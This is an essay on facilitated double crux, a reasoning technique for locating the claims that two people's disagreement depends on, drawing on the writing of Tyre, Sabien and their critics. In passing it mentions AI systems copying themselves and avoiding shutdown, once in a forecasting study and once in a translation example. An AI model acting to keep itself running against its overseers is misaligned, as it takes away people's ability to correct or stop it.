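# Facilitated double crux: using a neutral third person to work through research disagreements

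## What a double crux is, and whether there is usually one to find

Double crux is a technique two people can use to find out what their disagreement depends on. Each looks for a claim, usually a more specific one, that would change their own mind about the original question if they learned they were wrong about it. If the same claim would do this for both of them, it is a double crux, and they discuss it instead of the original question. In facilitated double crux, a third person, the facilitator, steers the conversation without arguing for either side. Eli Tyre, who has taught the technique more than anyone else at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), argues that hard conversations go much better with a facilitator. He has facilitated conversations between researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people intend.

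CFAR dates from 2012 and teaches reasoning skills at workshops. Duncan Sabien, then on its staff, wrote the first full public account of the technique, which CFAR posted on its site in 2016 and which reached LessWrong, a forum for people interested in reasoning and AI, in January 2017. He complained that ordinary argument wastes effort because people guess at what supports the other side's view and attack that, while hiding what supports their own. One person can spend ten minutes proving a side point that could never have changed the other's mind. Each person knows their own reasons far better than an opponent can guess them, so it takes less effort for each to say which points could change their mind.

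He sets out five steps. The two people find a disagreement, which can be a difference of confidence (60% against 90%) as well as a flat contradiction. They operationalize it, meaning that they restate it as a specific case, action or observation: whether you should have said hello to Steve in the office yesterday is easier to discuss than whether you should be more outgoing. They then look for double cruxes, either by listing their own cruxes separately and comparing, or by telling each other what would make them stop believing something. Next comes a check he calls resonating, in which both imagine the claim coming out each way and notice whether their view of the original question really moves. Then they repeat the process, often on the new claim, until they reach something they can look up or test. (Tyre does not endorse these steps as a procedure to follow in order.)

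A double crux conversation can succeed without resolving the disagreement. In *Double Crux*, the version he wrote for CFAR's handbook, Sabien counts the conversation a success when both people agree to the same if-then statements, such as that schools should have uniforms if they prevent bullying and shouldn't if they don't. The two people may still disagree about uniforms, but they have replaced an argument about what schools should do with a question about bullying that someone could collect evidence on.

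### What counts as a crux

A belief is a crux if changing your mind about it would also change your mind about the question in dispute. The EA Forum entry on the term gives the example of someone who works on AI safety because they believe transformative AI will arrive within a few decades, and who would move to another problem if they stopped believing it. A double crux is a claim that two people disagree about and that is a crux for both. For example, suppose Alice and Bob disagree about claim A, and claim B is their double crux. Alice believes both claims and Bob believes neither. Alice would give up A if she came to think B was false, and Bob would accept A if he came to think B was true.

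A double crux only has to be able to change each person's mind in one direction, away from their current view. In *A taxonomy of Cruxes*, Tyre describes a business owner who would certainly drop a project on learning that it would bankrupt the company, but would be merely undecided on learning that it wouldn't. The question of bankruptcy is still a crux for someone who now favours the project.

Some early readers of the LessWrong post worried that if both people accept "if B then A" and "if not B then not A", then A and B are equivalent, and they asked how an equivalent claim could explain anything. But the two claims are equivalent only given the pair's other shared assumptions, such as that uniforms are affordable and don't hurt learning. Under those assumptions, the bullying question and the policy question have the same answer, and the bullying question is much easier to investigate.

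Probabilities make this more exact. A person's confidence in A ought to satisfy

P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B).

Here are two invented pairs, Alice and Bob, and Carol and Dave.

| | P(B) | P(A given B) | P(A given not B) | P(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.83 |
| Bob | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.27 |
| Carol | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.80 |
| Dave | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.30 |

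Alice and Bob differ by 0.56 in their probabilities for A, entirely because they disagree about B. The gap is the difference B makes to A (0.7) times the difference between their probabilities for B (0.8). Once they settle B, they will agree on A, at either 0.9 or 0.2. They already hold the same if-then statements, which is the handbook's goal.

Carol and Dave are about as far apart, but learning whether B is true would not bring them closer. If B is true, Carol is at 0.9 and Dave is at 0.4. If it is false, Carol is at 0.7 and Dave is at 0.2, so the gap is 0.5 either way. They agree about B but disagree about what would follow from it. They might still have a double crux in whatever makes their if-then statements differ, but that isn't guaranteed. The technique's usefulness depends a good deal on which pair real disagreements resemble.

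### How often there is one

The most developed objection came from a critic on LessWrong who had worked in public health. He argued that most considered beliefs rest on many considerations, each of which raises or lowers confidence but may not be enough to change one's mind alone. On the existence of God, for example, he would remain fairly sceptical even if someone persuaded him that the argument from evil fails, and a believer persuaded that it succeeds might well go on believing for other reasons. He concluded that cruxes are rare on serious topics, and that double cruxes are much rarer because two people have to share one. He added that the ablest philosophers he knew usually disputed how much weight to give a piece of evidence, and seldom whether it counted or in which direction, which makes their disagreements more like Carol and Dave's.

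He supported this with a probability argument he called the crux rule. Suppose B is strictly a crux for A, so that without B you would not believe A at all. Then P(A given not B) is zero, so P(A) equals P(A given B) × P(B), which cannot be larger than P(B). A person should therefore never be more confident of a belief than of its crux. For example, someone might be 90% sure that raising taxes is bad and name "raising taxes would cause a recession" as the crux, but be only 60% sure of that. This person allows a 40% chance of no recession, so they should allow at least a 40% chance that raising taxes is not bad, but they allow only 10%. Having several cruxes lowers the limit further, and three independent ones at 80% each cap the belief at about 51%.

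Ordinary considerations have no such limit, because one can make up for another. The rule can therefore also be used to test whether people's supposed cruxes are real. The critic predicted that at least 25% of supposed cruxes would break the rule, even among careful people who knew the technique, and he offered to bet on it. When he first proposed the test, a CFAR staff member replied that CFAR couldn't gather the data at the time, and that he was not sure he disagreed with the prediction.

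A looser definition of crux partly escapes the rule. Suppose "changing your mind" only means falling below 50%. Someone who is 60% sure of B, certain of A if B holds and 40% sure of A if it doesn't, will be 76% sure of A. These beliefs are consistent, and B is still a crux because losing it would take them down to 40%. The tax example fails even this looser test. Someone who is 90% sure that raising taxes is bad and only 60% sure of a recession must remain at least 75% sure that it is bad after learning that no recession will come, so the recession is a strong consideration for them but not a crux.

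Sabien's formal wording in the handbook is looser still, requiring only that B have the potential to change either person's mind about A. Nearly every consideration meets that standard, so the critic's complaint that "crux" is a new word for an old idea seems fair under this wording. The original CFAR post even allows for two people who each have about eight "co-cruxes", any five of which would be enough, and sensibly advises them to say so and carry on in whatever way seems best. But none of the eight is a crux in either the strict or the 50% sense, because a person who loses one still has seven.

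Tyre has three replies of unequal strength. One is a toy example. You have many reasons to believe that falling objects accelerate at about 9.8 metres per second squared, such as textbooks, school experiments and your general trust in physics. If you found out that you were on the moon, those reasons would all still be sound, but they would no longer be relevant. He thinks that stubborn disagreements are often like this, with two people accepting the same evidence but differing over which of it is relevant. In a lightly fictionalized case, someone grants every point about the damage global warming will do but doesn't care about cutting emissions, because they expect things to get so bad that only geoengineering, deliberate intervention in the climate, could help. These examples show that a belief with many supports can have a crux, but not that most do, and Tyre himself allows that such cases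 may seem common to him because he looks for them.

Tyre's better argument, in *Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics*, is statistical. If Alice's and Bob's beliefs each rested on 50 independent considerations, the two would be very unlikely to disagree strongly, because nearly all 50 would have to point one way for Alice and the other way for Bob. More probably, the considerations are correlated because an underlying belief leads Alice to read most of them one way, and a contrary belief leads Bob to read them the other way. That underlying belief is the crux. This argument convincingly shows that a strong disagreement has some common source, but it is less clear whether that source is a belief that two people could state and examine. It could be a habit of trusting long theoretical arguments, or a temperament.

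The remaining reply is that a crux can have parts. Tyre's *A taxonomy of Cruxes* describes a man who would sign up for cryonics (having his body frozen after death in the hope of revival) only if it cost around $50 a month and he wanted to be identified with the people involved. Because neither change alone would move him, the two together make a conjunctive crux. Allowing conjunctive cruxes is a more principled way around the crux rule than loosening the definition, because the rule then applies to the chance that at least one of the supporting claims is true. The opponent of taxes could be 60% sure of a recession and 75% sure that the government would waste the money. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is 90%, so 90% opposition is consistent after all.

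It doesn't resolve the hard cases. The critic pointed out that when many considerations bear on a belief, many different combinations of them would be enough to overturn it, and no single combination is the obvious one to discuss. If there are eight co-cruxes and any five are enough to support the belief, there are 70 different sets of four whose loss would overturn it. Tyre partly concedes this. His rule of thumb is that two-part cruxes are common, three-part ones less so and ten-part ones implausible, and he treats a long list as a sign that the person has missed something simpler underneath.

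*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes what happened when capable people searched hard for cruxes on a difficult question. (An adversarial collaboration is a joint project in which people with opposed views agree on the questions or tests that should move them.) Over eight weeks in 2023, eleven people who doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and eleven who were worried about it looked for questions, mostly with answers due by 2030, that would shift their forecasts the most. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. The questions that mattered most to one group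 were mostly different from those that mattered most to the other.

That result is quite different from the Alice and Bob example. It doesn't directly refute Tyre, because the deadline ruled out any crux that would take longer to resolve and the participants weren't using CFAR's technique. It even gives some support to his idea of generating beliefs. Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to the sceptics' assumption that the world usually changes slowly, whereas the worried group started from what happened to other large mammals once humans arrived. But nobody can settle a difference like that by looking up the answer, and weeks of discussion barely changed either side's views.

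Tyre says that the technique works best when two people with strong intuitions have to make a practical decision together, and he may well be right that such disputes usually have a shared crux. About half the participants in CFAR's own workshop exercise reported finding one. Long-running research disagreements look more like the critic's cases. For these, it seems safer to search seriously for a double crux but expect that the search will sometimes turn up only a list of considerations that the two people weigh differently.

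### Two awkward cases

Finding a claim that fits the definition isn't always progress. In the comments on Tyre's post *The Basic Double Crux pattern*, a man who had tried the technique in one of Tyre's training sessions described a disagreement over whether advertising is bad on balance. The pair's double crux was how bad the bad parts of advertising are, since changing his mind about that would have changed either man's mind about advertising. The man felt this was a step sideways because it was "just a restatement of the initial disagreement".

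He was right, and the problem doesn't show up in the probabilities. If B merely restates A, P(A given B) is close to one, P(A given not B) is close to zero, and settling B would close the gap completely, but B is no easier to settle than A. So a useful double crux must also be more concrete than A and easier to find out about, which the CFAR post mentions only as an ideal. The man thought it would have helped to collect several cruxes and pick the most substantive. Tyre wasn't confident what would have helped. A participant in one of his sessions did better on the same topic by saying that he would change his mind if beer commercials in particular turned out not to destroy value, which one could at least begin to study.

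Another commenter on the same post noticed that a crux can be related in different ways to the belief it would overturn. Suppose Alice favours school uniforms, but would drop the idea if she learned that they don't reduce bullying. The effect on bullying may be what persuaded her. In that case, learning that they don't reduce it would remove her reason, and she should change her mind. Or she may have favoured uniforms for some other reason, and come to expect less bullying because she already favoured them. Then the news counts against uniforms, but her original reason remains, and she'll be confused. Or both opinions may come from a third source, such as a happy childhood at a school with uniforms. In that case she learns that something in her thinking is wrong but has no idea what it is.

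Tyre's *A taxonomy of Cruxes* separates causal cruxes, which you find by asking why you believe something, from evidential cruxes, which you find by asking what you could observe that would change your mind. The beer commercials were an evidential crux, because the man saw them as an especially clear instance of advertising's harm, not as his reason for opposing it. Tyre notes that the two kinds have the same logical form, and that a person may change their mind about the instance but not the general claim. He says they should then return to the general claim, add whatever was missing to the crux, and work down again. He has no separate category for beliefs with a shared source.

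The probabilities in the table would be the same in all three versions of Alice's story, because they measure only how far her confidence would move, not why. But the next question depends on her reason. If it was the effect on bullying, the pair can look for evidence about bullying; otherwise, somebody has to ask her what first made uniforms seem like a good idea.

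## Why a third person might help

Bob could ask Alice that question himself. But he wants to win her over, he is probably preparing his next point while she talks, and she may take the question as an attack. Tyre would bring in a facilitator. In *Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics*, he endorses facilitation of "basically all tricky conversations", whether or not they use the double crux technique. He gives his reasons across several posts and comments, and together they come to something like this:

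1. The participants' working memory, the small amount a person can keep in mind at once, is full of the subject itself, and should be.
2. Somebody also has to keep track of the conversation: the current point, the stage it has reached and the larger question it bears on.
3. People often talk past each other without noticing.
4. In hard conversations, most of the time goes on defensiveness and on translation (restating one participant's ideas in the concepts the other uses), and much less on finding cruxes.
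5. Someone with no side to defend can do this work better than either participant.

Anna Salamon, one of CFAR's founders, has said that she can do much of the tracking herself, but that when Tyre does it, she has more working memory left for understanding the other person and putting her own view into words. Writing things down can also reduce the load, and Tyre tells people to write down their chain of double cruxes and keep it in view. But the written chain helps little if neither person notices that the conversation has moved away from it.

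According to *Bioethics and the value of disagreement*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman found that scholars with opposing views often talked past each other, which is also Tyre's complaint, and that they cited evidence selectively. Tyre's usual remedy is for each person to keep paraphrasing what they think the other means. They can do this without a third person, but both have to remember to do it while they are annoyed, and an outsider is more likely to remember.

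The claim about time rests on Tyre's own experience. In a comment under *The Basic Double Crux pattern*, he wrote that he usually prefers to set aside at least four hours. Most of that time goes to dealing with people who get upset or defensive, or who feel compelled to stand up for something important, and to working out what one person means well enough to put it in the other's terms. He gave no breakdown, and people presumably bring him conversations that have already gone badly, so the proportion may be lower in ordinary disagreements. But if he is roughly right, two people who know what a double crux is and have only an hour will often run out of time before they can use it.

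### What the participants could do without one

The most debatable claim is that an outsider does this work better than the participants. Tyre grants that one person can paraphrase, operationalize and check their own cruxes even if the other doesn't cooperate, and that people with little interest in the truth often still like being listened to.

Tyre was a participant in one of his best examples of rescuing a conversation that had no facilitator. He had asked someone whether they would feel differently about the recent Black Lives Matter activity if its leaders were wrong about how to bring about social change. The other person avoided the question twice. When Tyre gently pointed this out, they worked out together that the protests were an expression of pain as well as a strategy, so saying yes would have felt like telling people to keep their pain to themselves. Tyre admits that this was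 an easy case, with someone he knew well who was practised at introspection.

Two skilled participants can presumably do better still. In 2017 Tyre wrote that most of the complete resolutions he could recall were between CFAR staff, who all knew the technique well. He says he teaches it with a facilitator because beginners find it hard to steer a conversation while examining their own beliefs. So the case for a facilitator seems strongest for beginners, and for conversations heated enough that experts have the same trouble.

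### What a facilitator can't fix

One reader objected that the technique works best when both people are equally interested in the truth, which rules out most real disagreements. Tyre broadly agreed, but he thinks apparent indifference to the truth is often a defence that people drop when someone is curious and sympathetic. That seems plausible when the cause is fear or pride. Incentives are harder to address, because a researcher whose salary depends on one approach will still depend on it after four hours of good conversation. Tyre accepts that incentives strongly shape what people believe, and says this makes him less hopeful about conversational tools in general.

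He also admits that he often can't make a conversation go well once it runs into a psychological blind spot, something a participant can't see in their own thinking, and that he knows of no method for dealing with one. *Better debates*, a list of untested suggestions by the blogger tsvibt, proposes that a facilitator point out when someone keeps evading a question. This may work in milder cases, but it won't help someone who still can't see the problem after the facilitator points it out.

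Translation takes up much of Tyre's time, and a facilitator can't restate one researcher's idea in another's concepts without understanding both. The participants can reject a bad translation, but only if they notice it is bad. Office quarrels may well be different. Batista (2026), in *How to Facilitate a Conflict on Your Team*, tells managers that a facilitator looks after the process and needn't be an expert or have a view on who is right. For research disagreements, one option is to split the work, as tsvibt suggests, so that one or two people guide the conversation while others check facts, map the argument and record how each debater uses the important terms.

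However, someone who understands AI alignment well enough to translate between two researchers probably has opinions about it. A facilitator chooses which point to pursue and when to interrupt, so even a slight preference could unintentionally bias the conversation. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who recommends Tyre's facilitation, says that trusting the facilitator is very important. Salamon particularly values Tyre's habit of sticking to what people say without secretly deciding who is right. Participants can also dismiss him partway through, as Salamon does fairly often. They need that option because, by Tyre's account, a facilitator who intervenes a lot can help much more than a quiet one but can also do much more harm.

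The technique also handles only two people at a time. If three people disagree, Tyre would have two of them talk first and then one of those two talk to the third. He doubts this can coordinate more than about six people. Even if each extra person needed only one more conversation, six people would need five conversations, or 20 hours at his usual minimum of four hours each. A small team with a decision to make might reasonably spend that long, but the technique won't settle a dispute that divides a whole research field.

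### Whether the cruxes do the work

If most of the four hours goes on defensiveness and translation, the cruxes themselves may contribute little. Lewis, who devised the crux rule, made this objection to the technique as a whole in *Contra double crux* (2017). Lewis argued that the benefit comes from good habits the technique presupposes, such as treating the other person as a collaborator and being willing to change one's mind. On this view, two people who already have these habits would gain nothing more by looking for a double crux.

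He compared the technique to meditation. Suppose meditation helps people only by getting them to relax, and everything else said about it is nonsense. It would still be worth doing, and might even be the easiest way to relax, but the theory behind it wouldn't explain why it helps. Similarly, people could come away from a double crux conversation pleased with their progress even if the cruxes had nothing to do with it.

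He also described what he had seen very able philosophers do instead. Each offers the considerations that matter most to them. They rank these by how much changing their minds about each would shift their overall confidence, then discuss them in that order, moving on when the next looks more promising. They don't have to find a point on which both of their views depend.

Sabien replied that good habits are hard to teach directly. People readily agree that they should be curious and open-minded, then forget it during an argument. Telling them to look for cruxes gives them something specific to do, and in his experience they then act more curious and open-minded. He pointed to an informal comparison at one CFAR workshop, where people who had learned double crux did better than people he had taught about good conversation in general. He conceded, however, that only the double crux group had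 been pushed to operationalize.

That difference could explain a lot, because Tyre attributes about 60% of the technique's power to being specific. He half agrees with people who say the basic habits are the important part, and he spends most of his training sessions on them. But he also thinks double cruxes give people an efficient route through a disagreement. People can follow a chain of double cruxes down to something they can settle, then work back up and find that they have changed their minds about the original question.

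Sabien's reply is a good defence of teaching the technique, but it matters less when a facilitator can ask for examples and paraphrases, whether or not anyone mentions cruxes. Lewis's objection therefore does little to weaken the case for a third person. If Lewis is right, a patient listener who has never heard of a crux might do nearly as well as Tyre.

Tyre estimates that about 40% of his repertoire comes from outside the double crux technique. He sometimes lists all the key considerations and works through them one at a time, somewhat like Lewis's philosophers. He says this absolutely requires skilful facilitation, because people jump between considerations unless they feel sure that someone has recorded the rest and will come back to them. So a facilitator may be most useful in the long-running research disagreements where a double crux is hardest to find.

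### Hours or years

Even four hours may be far too short. Raymond Arnold, who works on LessWrong, argues in *Karate Kid and Realistic Expectations for Disagreement Resolution* that two people can make a serious effort for 20 hours and each still feel that the other is missing the point. He thinks people expect disagreements to go like a training montage in a film, where a beginner becomes an expert in a few minutes. He has seen major disagreements end in hours, and occasionally in five minutes. But when people think in very different frameworks, he considers years fairly normal, and he isn't sure he has ever seen a years-long disagreement resolve completely.

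Scheduling causes part of the delay. Arnold suggests that explaining a complicated view might take 30 hours, and people rarely set aside more than four at once. That would be seven or eight of Tyre's sessions, and a facilitator could plausibly reduce the number. Other delays would be harder to shorten. Someone may follow an explanation but not really believe it until they have spent a year noticing examples. They may have first heard the idea from people who argued for it badly, or they may not feel able to accept it until others around them do.

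Arnold's best-known example is the debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, and Robin Hanson, an economist, about whether AI would improve so suddenly that a single project would end up ahead of all the others. They didn't resolve it, but the wider argument progressed over the following years. Arnold gives much of the credit to an essay by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, which helped some people stop talking past each other. Christiano was arguing for his own position, so this is a counterexample to the idea that the third person should have no side to defend.

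One commenter replied that famous failures are weak evidence of how hard disagreements are to resolve. For example, if Hanson's aim in debating was to be an interesting contrarian, the debate would have gone unresolved even if the question had been easy to settle. The commenter thought the main obstacle was a bad process, and that the LessWrong team's own disagreements lingered because its members avoided conflict and didn't tie their beliefs to testable predictions.

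Arnold accepted that most people are not very good at disagreeing, but thought that one person's best effort could solve at most half the problem. If you stop trying to win while the other person keeps trying, you may just end up in a weaker position. He wanted a procedure that would let both people stop at the same time, and a facilitator they both trust seems an obvious way to provide one.

The commenter is right that an unresolved debate isn't necessarily intractable, but he doesn't show that a better process would have resolved it. Experience in science partly supports Arnold. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory*, a lecture on joint experiments between rival researchers, warns that one or two such experiments won't resolve a debate that has lasted a decade. A single conversation is unlikely to do so either, however good the facilitator.

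### Moderators, mediators and arbiters

A debate moderator divides speaking time between people who are trying to persuade an audience. Constantin (2017), in *Gleanings from Double Crux on "The Craft is Not The Community"*, observes that even the most respectful debates are contests, whereas double crux tries only to find exactly where two people disagree. A double crux facilitator therefore has no reason to give both people equal time, and may interrupt an excellent speech because it has nothing to do with the crux. The two people can still debate afterwards, and they are less likely to talk past each other when they do.

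A mediator helps people in conflict reach terms they can live with, whether or not anyone's beliefs become more accurate. One mediator advertising on the EA Forum offers to help AI safety organisations with conflicts, communication training and burnout. Two colleagues could work together happily after this kind of help and still disagree about their research. Tyre does some mediation as well as facilitating double crux. He borrows from nonviolent communication, a method for talking about feelings and needs without blame, and he thinks it suits most everyday conflicts better than double crux does.

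The neutral arbiter of an adversarial collaboration, unlike a facilitator, may have to make decisions. Kahneman and another psychologist, Ralph Hertwig, disagreed about a common error in which people judge "A and B" to be more likely than A alone. Hertwig claimed that the error disappears when the question is about frequencies. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) describes how the two agreed on tests and ran them with an arbiter's help. Scholars quoted in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* recommend an arbiter both sides trust, partly to settle disputes about study design.

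Unlike an arbiter, a facilitator has no authority to settle disputes. If Alice and Bob can't agree on whether a particular study of bullying would be a fair test, the facilitator can ask each of them what result would change their mind, but can't decide whether the test is fair. However, a facilitator could help rivals identify exactly what they disagree about, which they must do before they can design a fair test and before an arbiter has anything to decide.

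## What the facilitator does, step by step

To find out exactly what two people disagree about, a facilitator can start from any reason that one of them gives. Tyre's method, in *The Basic Double Crux pattern*, puts that reason through four moves:

1. Restate the first person's point and ask whether the restatement is right.
2. Ask whether the point is a crux for them: if it turned out to be false, would they change their mind about the original question?
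3. Ask whether the second person believes the point.
4. If they don't, ask whether it is a crux for them too: if it turned out to be true, would they change their mind?

His example is deliberately silly. Alex loves tea and thinks more people should drink it, while Barbra thinks nobody should. The facilitator asks Barbra why, and she says that tea causes cancer. The facilitator repeats this back, and she confirms it. The facilitator then asks whether she would be fine with people drinking tea if it didn't cause cancer, and she says yes. Alex thinks the cancer claim is crazy. The facilitator asks Alex to set aside how realistic it seems and say what would follow if it were true, and Alex agrees that people then shouldn't drink tea. So "tea causes cancer" is a double crux. They write it down and start again, with that claim as the new disagreement.

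Tyre finds that people usually discover double cruxes this way, when one person checks whether the other's point would change their own mind, and less often by listing their cruxes separately and comparing them.

He stops the example there, but we can continue it. Suppose Barbra is relying on a study in which heavy tea drinkers had more throat cancer. She would drop her claim if something other than the tea explained the difference, and Alex would accept it if nothing else did. They look up the study and find that the extra cancer appeared only in people who drank their tea scalding hot, and that other scalding drinks had the same effect. They then return to their earlier questions. Tea apparently doesn't cause cancer if it isn't too hot, so Barbra now says people should drink it as long as they let it cool, and Alex may want to start doing that.

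It's worth asking each question again on the way up, because Sabien warns that people sometimes settle a claim without changing their original belief. A claim's effect on the original question also shrinks as the chain gets longer. Suppose someone's confidence in each claim differs by 70 percentage points depending on whether the claim below it is true. Over three links, the bottom claim changes their confidence in the original question by 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 points, if the lower claims matter only through the chain. With links of 90 points, the change would be about 73 points. A facilitator therefore has good reason to prefer a few strong links to many moderate ones.

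### Inconvenient answers

The tea conversation goes smoothly because the answers are yes, yes, no and yes. Tyre warns that in practice at least one answer will probably differ, and that the facilitator has to respond to it. He doesn't discuss each different answer, but the definition of a double crux suggests what each would mean.

Barbra might say that the facilitator has misunderstood her. She can easily explain again, but Alex should hear the correction, since Alex may have misunderstood her in the same way.

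Or she might agree with the restatement but say it isn't a crux. Cancer may be only one of her reasons for opposing tea, so the facilitator could ask about the others. If she also thinks tea keeps people awake, and would change her mind only if both claims turned out to be false, she has a conjunctive crux of the kind Tyre describes in *A taxonomy of Cruxes*. If she can't think of anything that would change her mind, the cancer claim probably isn't why she opposes tea, and the facilitator could ask when she started to dislike the idea.

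Alex might also believe that tea causes cancer. The two then agree on the facts but disagree about what follows from them, like Carol and Dave. Perhaps Alex thinks the pleasure is worth a small risk. The facilitator could take that as the new point and repeat the four moves, starting with Alex.

Finally, Alex might reject the cancer claim but say that it wouldn't matter even if it were true, because adults should drink what they like. The claim is then a crux only for Barbra. If it is easy to check, they may as well check it, since the result could still change her mind. Otherwise it makes sense to switch to Alex's reason, which suggests that the argument was partly about personal freedom.

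### What real conversations add

Before the participants meet, Tyre has a half-hour call to find out whether he can help. He prefers to talk to each person alone, up to a week ahead, so that he understands both views when the conversation begins.

Few people give reasons as short as Barbra's. They usually talk for many paragraphs around their main point, so the facilitator has to reduce the explanation to a short statement, or a very short story, that the speaker agrees leaves out nothing important. Tyre calls this distillation. The statement can have several parts, but he wants the speaker to agree with it enthusiastically before he asks whether it is a crux. He added this advice to his post mainly because of the training conversation about advertising, in which the double crux turned out to restate the disagreement. If someone had first clarified which harms of advertising the man had in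 mind, the pair might have found something they could investigate.

If a point is still vague, Tyre likes to ask for a specific best-case scenario. For example, someone who wants their organisation to be more ambitious could describe what it would be doing in two years if everything went well. In *Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics*, he estimates that about half of disagreements disappear once people operationalize them, though he adds that this happens less often than people think. He sees it as a warning sign if two people seem to agree about all the facts and every specific case but still feel differently about the question.

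The facilitator also has to choose whose point to test first. Tyre's rule of thumb is to start with whoever is closer to making a positive claim that goes beyond the default view. That would be Barbra, since most people assume tea is harmless. The rule is less helpful when participants disagree about what the default is, as the sceptical and the worried AI forecasters did.

Each of the four moves might take fifteen minutes, so in practice they are more like phases. At that rate, one link takes an hour, and a four-hour session covers at most four. The facilitator keeps track of the current phase, what the participants have established and what they need to do next, and summarizes these when the participants get lost. The written chain of double cruxes makes this easier. tsvibt would also hold several rounds, each beginning with a summary of the previous ones, so that participants could collect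 data in between.

Breaks like that would help with a problem one reader of CFAR's handbook described. Several people who practised the technique were discussing whether a surgeon was operating correctly. None of them knew any medicine, but they kept looking for a testable claim among the things they already believed instead of opening a textbook. A facilitator who notices this can end the session early and send everyone to read.

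### Understanding both people

In 2019 Tyre described his aim as helping the participants actually understand each other, which he thinks is harder than most people realize. He hopes to reach the moment when something the other person said that sounded absurd starts to seem like a natural way to think. His list of what this involves goes well beyond the four moves.

He tracks each person's state of mind and what is at stake for them. In one of his anonymized cases, a man thinks a woman's project would do more harm than good and that she should drop it, but she has spent a year on it and is about to launch. If a facilitator asks her whether some flaw in the project would be a crux, she may hear it as asking whether she has wasted a year. It would probably help for the facilitator to acknowledge this openly, and to discuss the flaw separately from what she should do about it.

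Tyre also helps people who don't accept an argument but can't say why. The facilitator could go through the argument one step at a time and ask the person where it starts to feel wrong. The person may also just need quiet to think, and tsvibt suggests that the facilitator ask the other participant to give them a moment.

When two people are talking past each other, Tyre first asks them to paraphrase or operationalize. If that doesn't work, he learns each view himself until its concepts feel natural to him, then translates arguments between them. Suppose one researcher says that an AI system "wants" to stay switched on, and another takes this as a claim about feelings and dismisses it. A facilitator might restate it as a prediction that, in many different situations, the system will choose actions that keep it running. The second researcher can then ask for evidence. But the first has to confirm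 that the restatement is what they meant, because a translation can easily turn a bold claim into a weaker one that nobody disputes.

### When the four moves stall

One commenter on Tyre's pattern thought that it usually fails at the hypothetical question. He said that people asked what they would think if vaccines caused autism will reply that vaccines don't, and that the only study claiming so has been debunked. He thought nearly everyone, himself included, does this with their core beliefs. Another reader thought he was underestimating people, since those the reader regularly dealt with could at least make a serious attempt to answer.

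Tyre accepted much of the complaint. He suspects that some people can't separate "what if it were true?" from "is it true?", and he finds that anyone can lose the ability when a conversation gets heated. People used to arguing in public have another reason to refuse the hypothetical, because admitting that a claim would change your mind can sound like endorsing it. This seems a good reason to hold such conversations in private, as Tyre nearly always does.

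His main advice is to be sincerely curious and to look for two questions that the person has run together, as he did in the conversation about the Black Lives Matter protests. He also suggests offering your own cruxes as a sign of good faith. A facilitator has no side and so no cruxes to offer, but could ask the other participant to share theirs first.

Sometimes a participant has a strong intuition but can't explain it. Tyre suggests testing it on many examples, changing the details to see when the person's answer changes. He imagines Alice leaning towards open borders and Bob against, though neither knows any economics or trusts their own judgement on the subject. He considers this a great place to start. A facilitator might ask Bob how he would feel if immigrants could work but not vote, or if they all spoke the local language. If only the vote matters to him, his intuition is probably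 about politics. Tyre says there is almost always some way to draw out an intuition like this. He takes a similar approach to values, and suspects that most apparent clashes of fundamental values would have gone better with different questions.

When a belief rests on many considerations, Tyre can fall back on listing them all. Before discussing any item, the participants check that each is relevant and that the list is complete, and they can break a large item into its own list. One way to test completeness would be to ask, "Would you change your mind if every item on the list came out the other way?" This is the crux question applied to the whole list, and a "no" means that something important is missing.

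### A facilitated conversation about forecasting

Tyre's own conversations are mostly confidential, so one of the better public examples is a 2019 conversation with an anonymous facilitator. Ozzie Gooen, who builds forecasting software, and Vaniver, a regular LessWrong contributor, spent several hours discussing whether better forecasting tools would be worth building. Vaniver was doubtful because prediction markets, where people bet on future events, are already fairly easy to run, but most organisations don't use them.

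After one long speech from Vaniver, the facilitator suspected that Gooen was about to answer all of it and asked him to summarise the main points. Gooen said in his summary that Vaniver seemed sceptical about getting more useful predictions in AI, but Vaniver said he might be excited about it. If the facilitator hadn't asked, Gooen could easily have argued against a view Vaniver didn't hold.

The facilitator later asked Vaniver to imagine being Gooen and to say which parts of the project he still didn't believe in. Vaniver said he would have explored the possibilities differently, and that he couldn't picture what success would look like in seven years. When the facilitator paraphrased this as not being sold on the plans, Vaniver said that was too strong, because he didn't yet have a clear enough picture of them to judge. When the facilitator returned to the subject after a break, Vaniver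 said he had changed his mind and was now more hopeful about selling forecasting to organisations in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible) than to ordinary businesses.

Near the end, Vaniver named two of Gooen's cruxes. Gooen would give up the project if there were something better to build, or if more capable teams had already tried and failed. Gooen agreed that both were cruxes. But nobody asked whether either was also a crux for Vaniver, so the pair never completed the four moves.

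The second crux looked promising. Vaniver had argued that if forecasting were easy in the relevant ways, even crude early tools would have succeeded. Gooen thought the tools were still basic because little work had gone into them, perhaps one or two years of engineering for one well-known site. The facilitator could have asked Vaniver whether he would be optimistic if he came to agree that nobody had made a serious attempt.

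When the facilitator asked Gooen to repeat the cruxes, he said he was a bit panicked and felt he was getting cornered. Vaniver repeated them for him. Asking someone to paraphrase is usually friendly, but after several hours in front of an audience it can evidently feel like an exam. This is one reason for a facilitator to keep track of people's state of mind.

### Learning to do it

Tyre thinks he can teach the basic knack of finding double cruxes in about three hours. He doubts that most people picked it up from CFAR's workshop class, which lasted 55 to 70 minutes. In one of his exercises, people take statements of the form "A because B" and check whether B is a crux for A. He also recommends practising alone with internal double crux, a related CFAR technique for two conflicting parts of the same person.

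Facilitating hard conversations takes much longer to learn. In 2019 Tyre said he knew something like 50 to 70 sub-skills. He uses methods from outside double crux, including nonviolent communication, ways of managing people's intentions and goals, and ways of helping someone put a half-formed idea into words. He is very sceptical that anyone can teach most of the important skills except in person and more or less one to one.

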